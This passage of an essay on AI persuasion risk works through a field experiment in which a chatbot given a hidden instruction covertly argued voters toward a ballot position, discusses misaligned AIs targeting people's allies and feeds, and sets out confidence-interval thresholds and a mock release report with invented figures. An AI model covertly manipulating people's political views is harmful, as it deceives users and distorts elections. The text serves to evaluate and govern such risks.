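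*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a future AI system could target a person's allies and social media feeds as well as the person, who might be unable to avoid it. This is speculation about AI that doesn't exist yet, but the experiments so far can't refute it because they tested one chatbot at a time. The researchers who compared AI with debaters and canvassers think it is settled that AI can out-persuade people. In a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, they say the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" it will do so.

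Velez and colleagues partly answer the point about reach, since the participants with the most openings for persuasion were no more persuaded than the rest. Grok's outburst also became news, and a covert manipulator would want to avoid that attention. But an audit may find manipulation only after the vote, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

We can get a rough idea of how much is at stake with the field experiment's own numbers. The hidden instruction led to a persuasive conversation for an extra 51 percent of people and moved those it reached by 0.068 SD, which averages out at 0.034 SD. Suppose new product features raised the 51 percent to 90, and extra training made each remark half as persuasive again, the same proportional gain as the small model's in *Levers*. The average effect would then be

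0.90 × 0.068 × 1.5 ≈ 0.092 SD.

That is nearly three times the measured effect, so the capability side is right that a test of today's product can quickly become outdated. But it is only a quarter of the open conversation's effect, so the laboratory figure would still have been a poor forecast.

It makes sense to choose which safeguards to prepare based on a model's capability, because a company can change the model's reach by redesigning its home page in far less time than it takes to run a new experiment. Reach matters more for deciding how strict the safeguards need to be for a particular release. Google DeepMind's framework follows roughly this order, with capability assessed first and the scope of the release considered afterwards. A capability threshold also needs to separate one model from another. Most frontier models already shift opinions in a conversation, so a threshold of "can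 persuade people" would catch nearly all of them. A threshold of "persuades clearly better than the models people already have" would be more useful.

### Armies made both mistakes

A high score can be mistaken for a measure of persuasive power, as happened with the Gulf War leaflets when people applied a figure for some 250 prisoners to 300,000 troops. Reading the Shanghai laboratory's 98.8 percent as the share of *people* a model can persuade is the same mistake.

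The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none. The low number of defectors in Vietnam, for example, didn't show that the leaflets had failed. Interviews with German prisoners could hardly have revealed the link between Nazi radio and medals that researchers later found in soldiers' records. In AI testing, a real effect can easily go undetected when the sample is small.

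### What a one-point shift rules out

For example, in the field experiment, Velez and colleagues treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary ballot, counting neutral answers as votes against. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved this vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The result isn't statistically significant, so a headline might say that the chatbot had no effect on votes.

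To see what the interval means for an election, we can double it to get the change in the winning margin.

| Change in percentage points | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" vote among the chatbot's users | −1.6 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Margin, if every voter uses the chatbot | −3.2 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Margin, if 40 percent of voters use it | −1.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Even the top right-hand figures are far from a landslide. The single open conversation moved the imaginary vote by 21 points, and the experiment clearly rules out an effect near that size for the hidden instruction, but not one large enough to decide a close race. If "no" was going to win by half a point and 40 percent of voters used the chatbot, the central estimate would reverse the result. The lower end of the range would mean that the chatbot had pushed voters towards "no", which the data can't rule out either.

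This calculation assumes that the chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction with the same average effect. In the experiment, it instead argued against whatever each person already thought. It had a larger effect on opponents of basic income (0.057 SD) than on supporters (0.022 SD), though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. A company that wanted a "yes" vote would mainly need to move the opponents. But most people hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income, so the effect in a real election would probably be smaller.

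The experiment was also unlikely to detect a one-point shift in votes, because its standard error was 1.36 points. If the true effect were one point, an ordinary two-sided test would detect it only about 11 percent of the time. The effect would have to be about 3.8 points for the test to have the usual 80 percent power. Shrinking the margin of error from 2.7 points to 0.5 would require about 28 times as many respondents, or roughly 73,000.

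The researchers' main measure, a scale based on three questions, is more sensitive. If votes moved in proportion to it, the hidden instruction's effect would be about 2 points, with an interval from about 0 to 4, or about a tenth of the open conversation's 21 points. Votes may not move in proportion, but the 2-point estimate is a reason not to round the one-point estimate down to zero.

It is better to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and then see where the confidence interval lies relative to that threshold, than to ask whether a result is significant. For example, a regulator might set the limit at 2 points. The first, third and fourth results here are invented.

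| Measured effect and interval (points) | Statistically significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | Yes | There is an effect, but it is below the limit |
| 1.0 (−1.6 to 3.7) | No | Undecided |
| 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.1) | No | Any effect is probably below the limit |
| 5.0 (3.0 to 7.0) | Yes | The effect is above the limit |

Only the third row shows a reassuring null result. The result in the second row requires more data, or precautions until the data arrive. If a company could pass by finding no significant effect, it would have an incentive to run the smallest experiment allowed. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit gives the company a reason to recruit more people.

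Choosing the limit is partly a political judgement. Two points may be tolerable for opinions on a minor policy but far too many for a presidential election. Someone other than the team that wants to release the model should probably set the limit.

### A model report

Below is an example of a one-page report for a release decision, with an invented model and figures. The tester has set a limit of 3 points for any increase over the previous model.

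| Entry | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release Model B as a general chatbot two months before a national election with the same safeguards as Model A |
| Claim | Told to argue for a policy position, Model B raises agreement by 9.0 points on a 0–100 scale, measured right after a conversation of up to ten turns |
| Version and instructions | Version of 3 November, before final safety training, told to be as persuasive as possible. The release version made a real attempt in 60 percent of 1,000 separate requests |
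| Audience | 2,400 UK adults from an online panel, in English. Starting ratings were spread across the scale, with an average of 48. The panel leaves out people without internet access |
| Comparison | Random assignment of 800 people each to Model B, Model A (also before safety training) or a chat with Model B about gardening |
| Uncertainty | Against the gardening chat: 9.0 points (95 percent interval 7.5 to 10.5). Against Model A: 1.2 points (−0.3 to 2.7) |
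| Duration | 3.2 points after a month (1.1 to 5.3), from the two-thirds who answered again |
| Behaviour | Not measured. The result doesn't show whether anyone would vote differently |
| Reach | Everyone in the experiment, by design. In ordinary use, about 6 percent of Model A's users discuss the election in a given month. If Model B argued one side to all of them, the average across all users would be about 0.5 points |
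| Who ran the test | A university team, paid by the developer. The team registered its analysis in advance and could publish without the developer's approval |
| Conclusion | The interval for the increase over Model A lies below 3 points, so the test supports releasing Model B with the same safeguards |
| What would change the decision | An interval that included 3 points would mean recruiting more people before release. One entirely above 3 would mean stronger safeguards or a delay. New training, new default instructions or a feature that suggests political topics would mean a new test. So would usage logs showing that more than 15 percent of users discuss the election |
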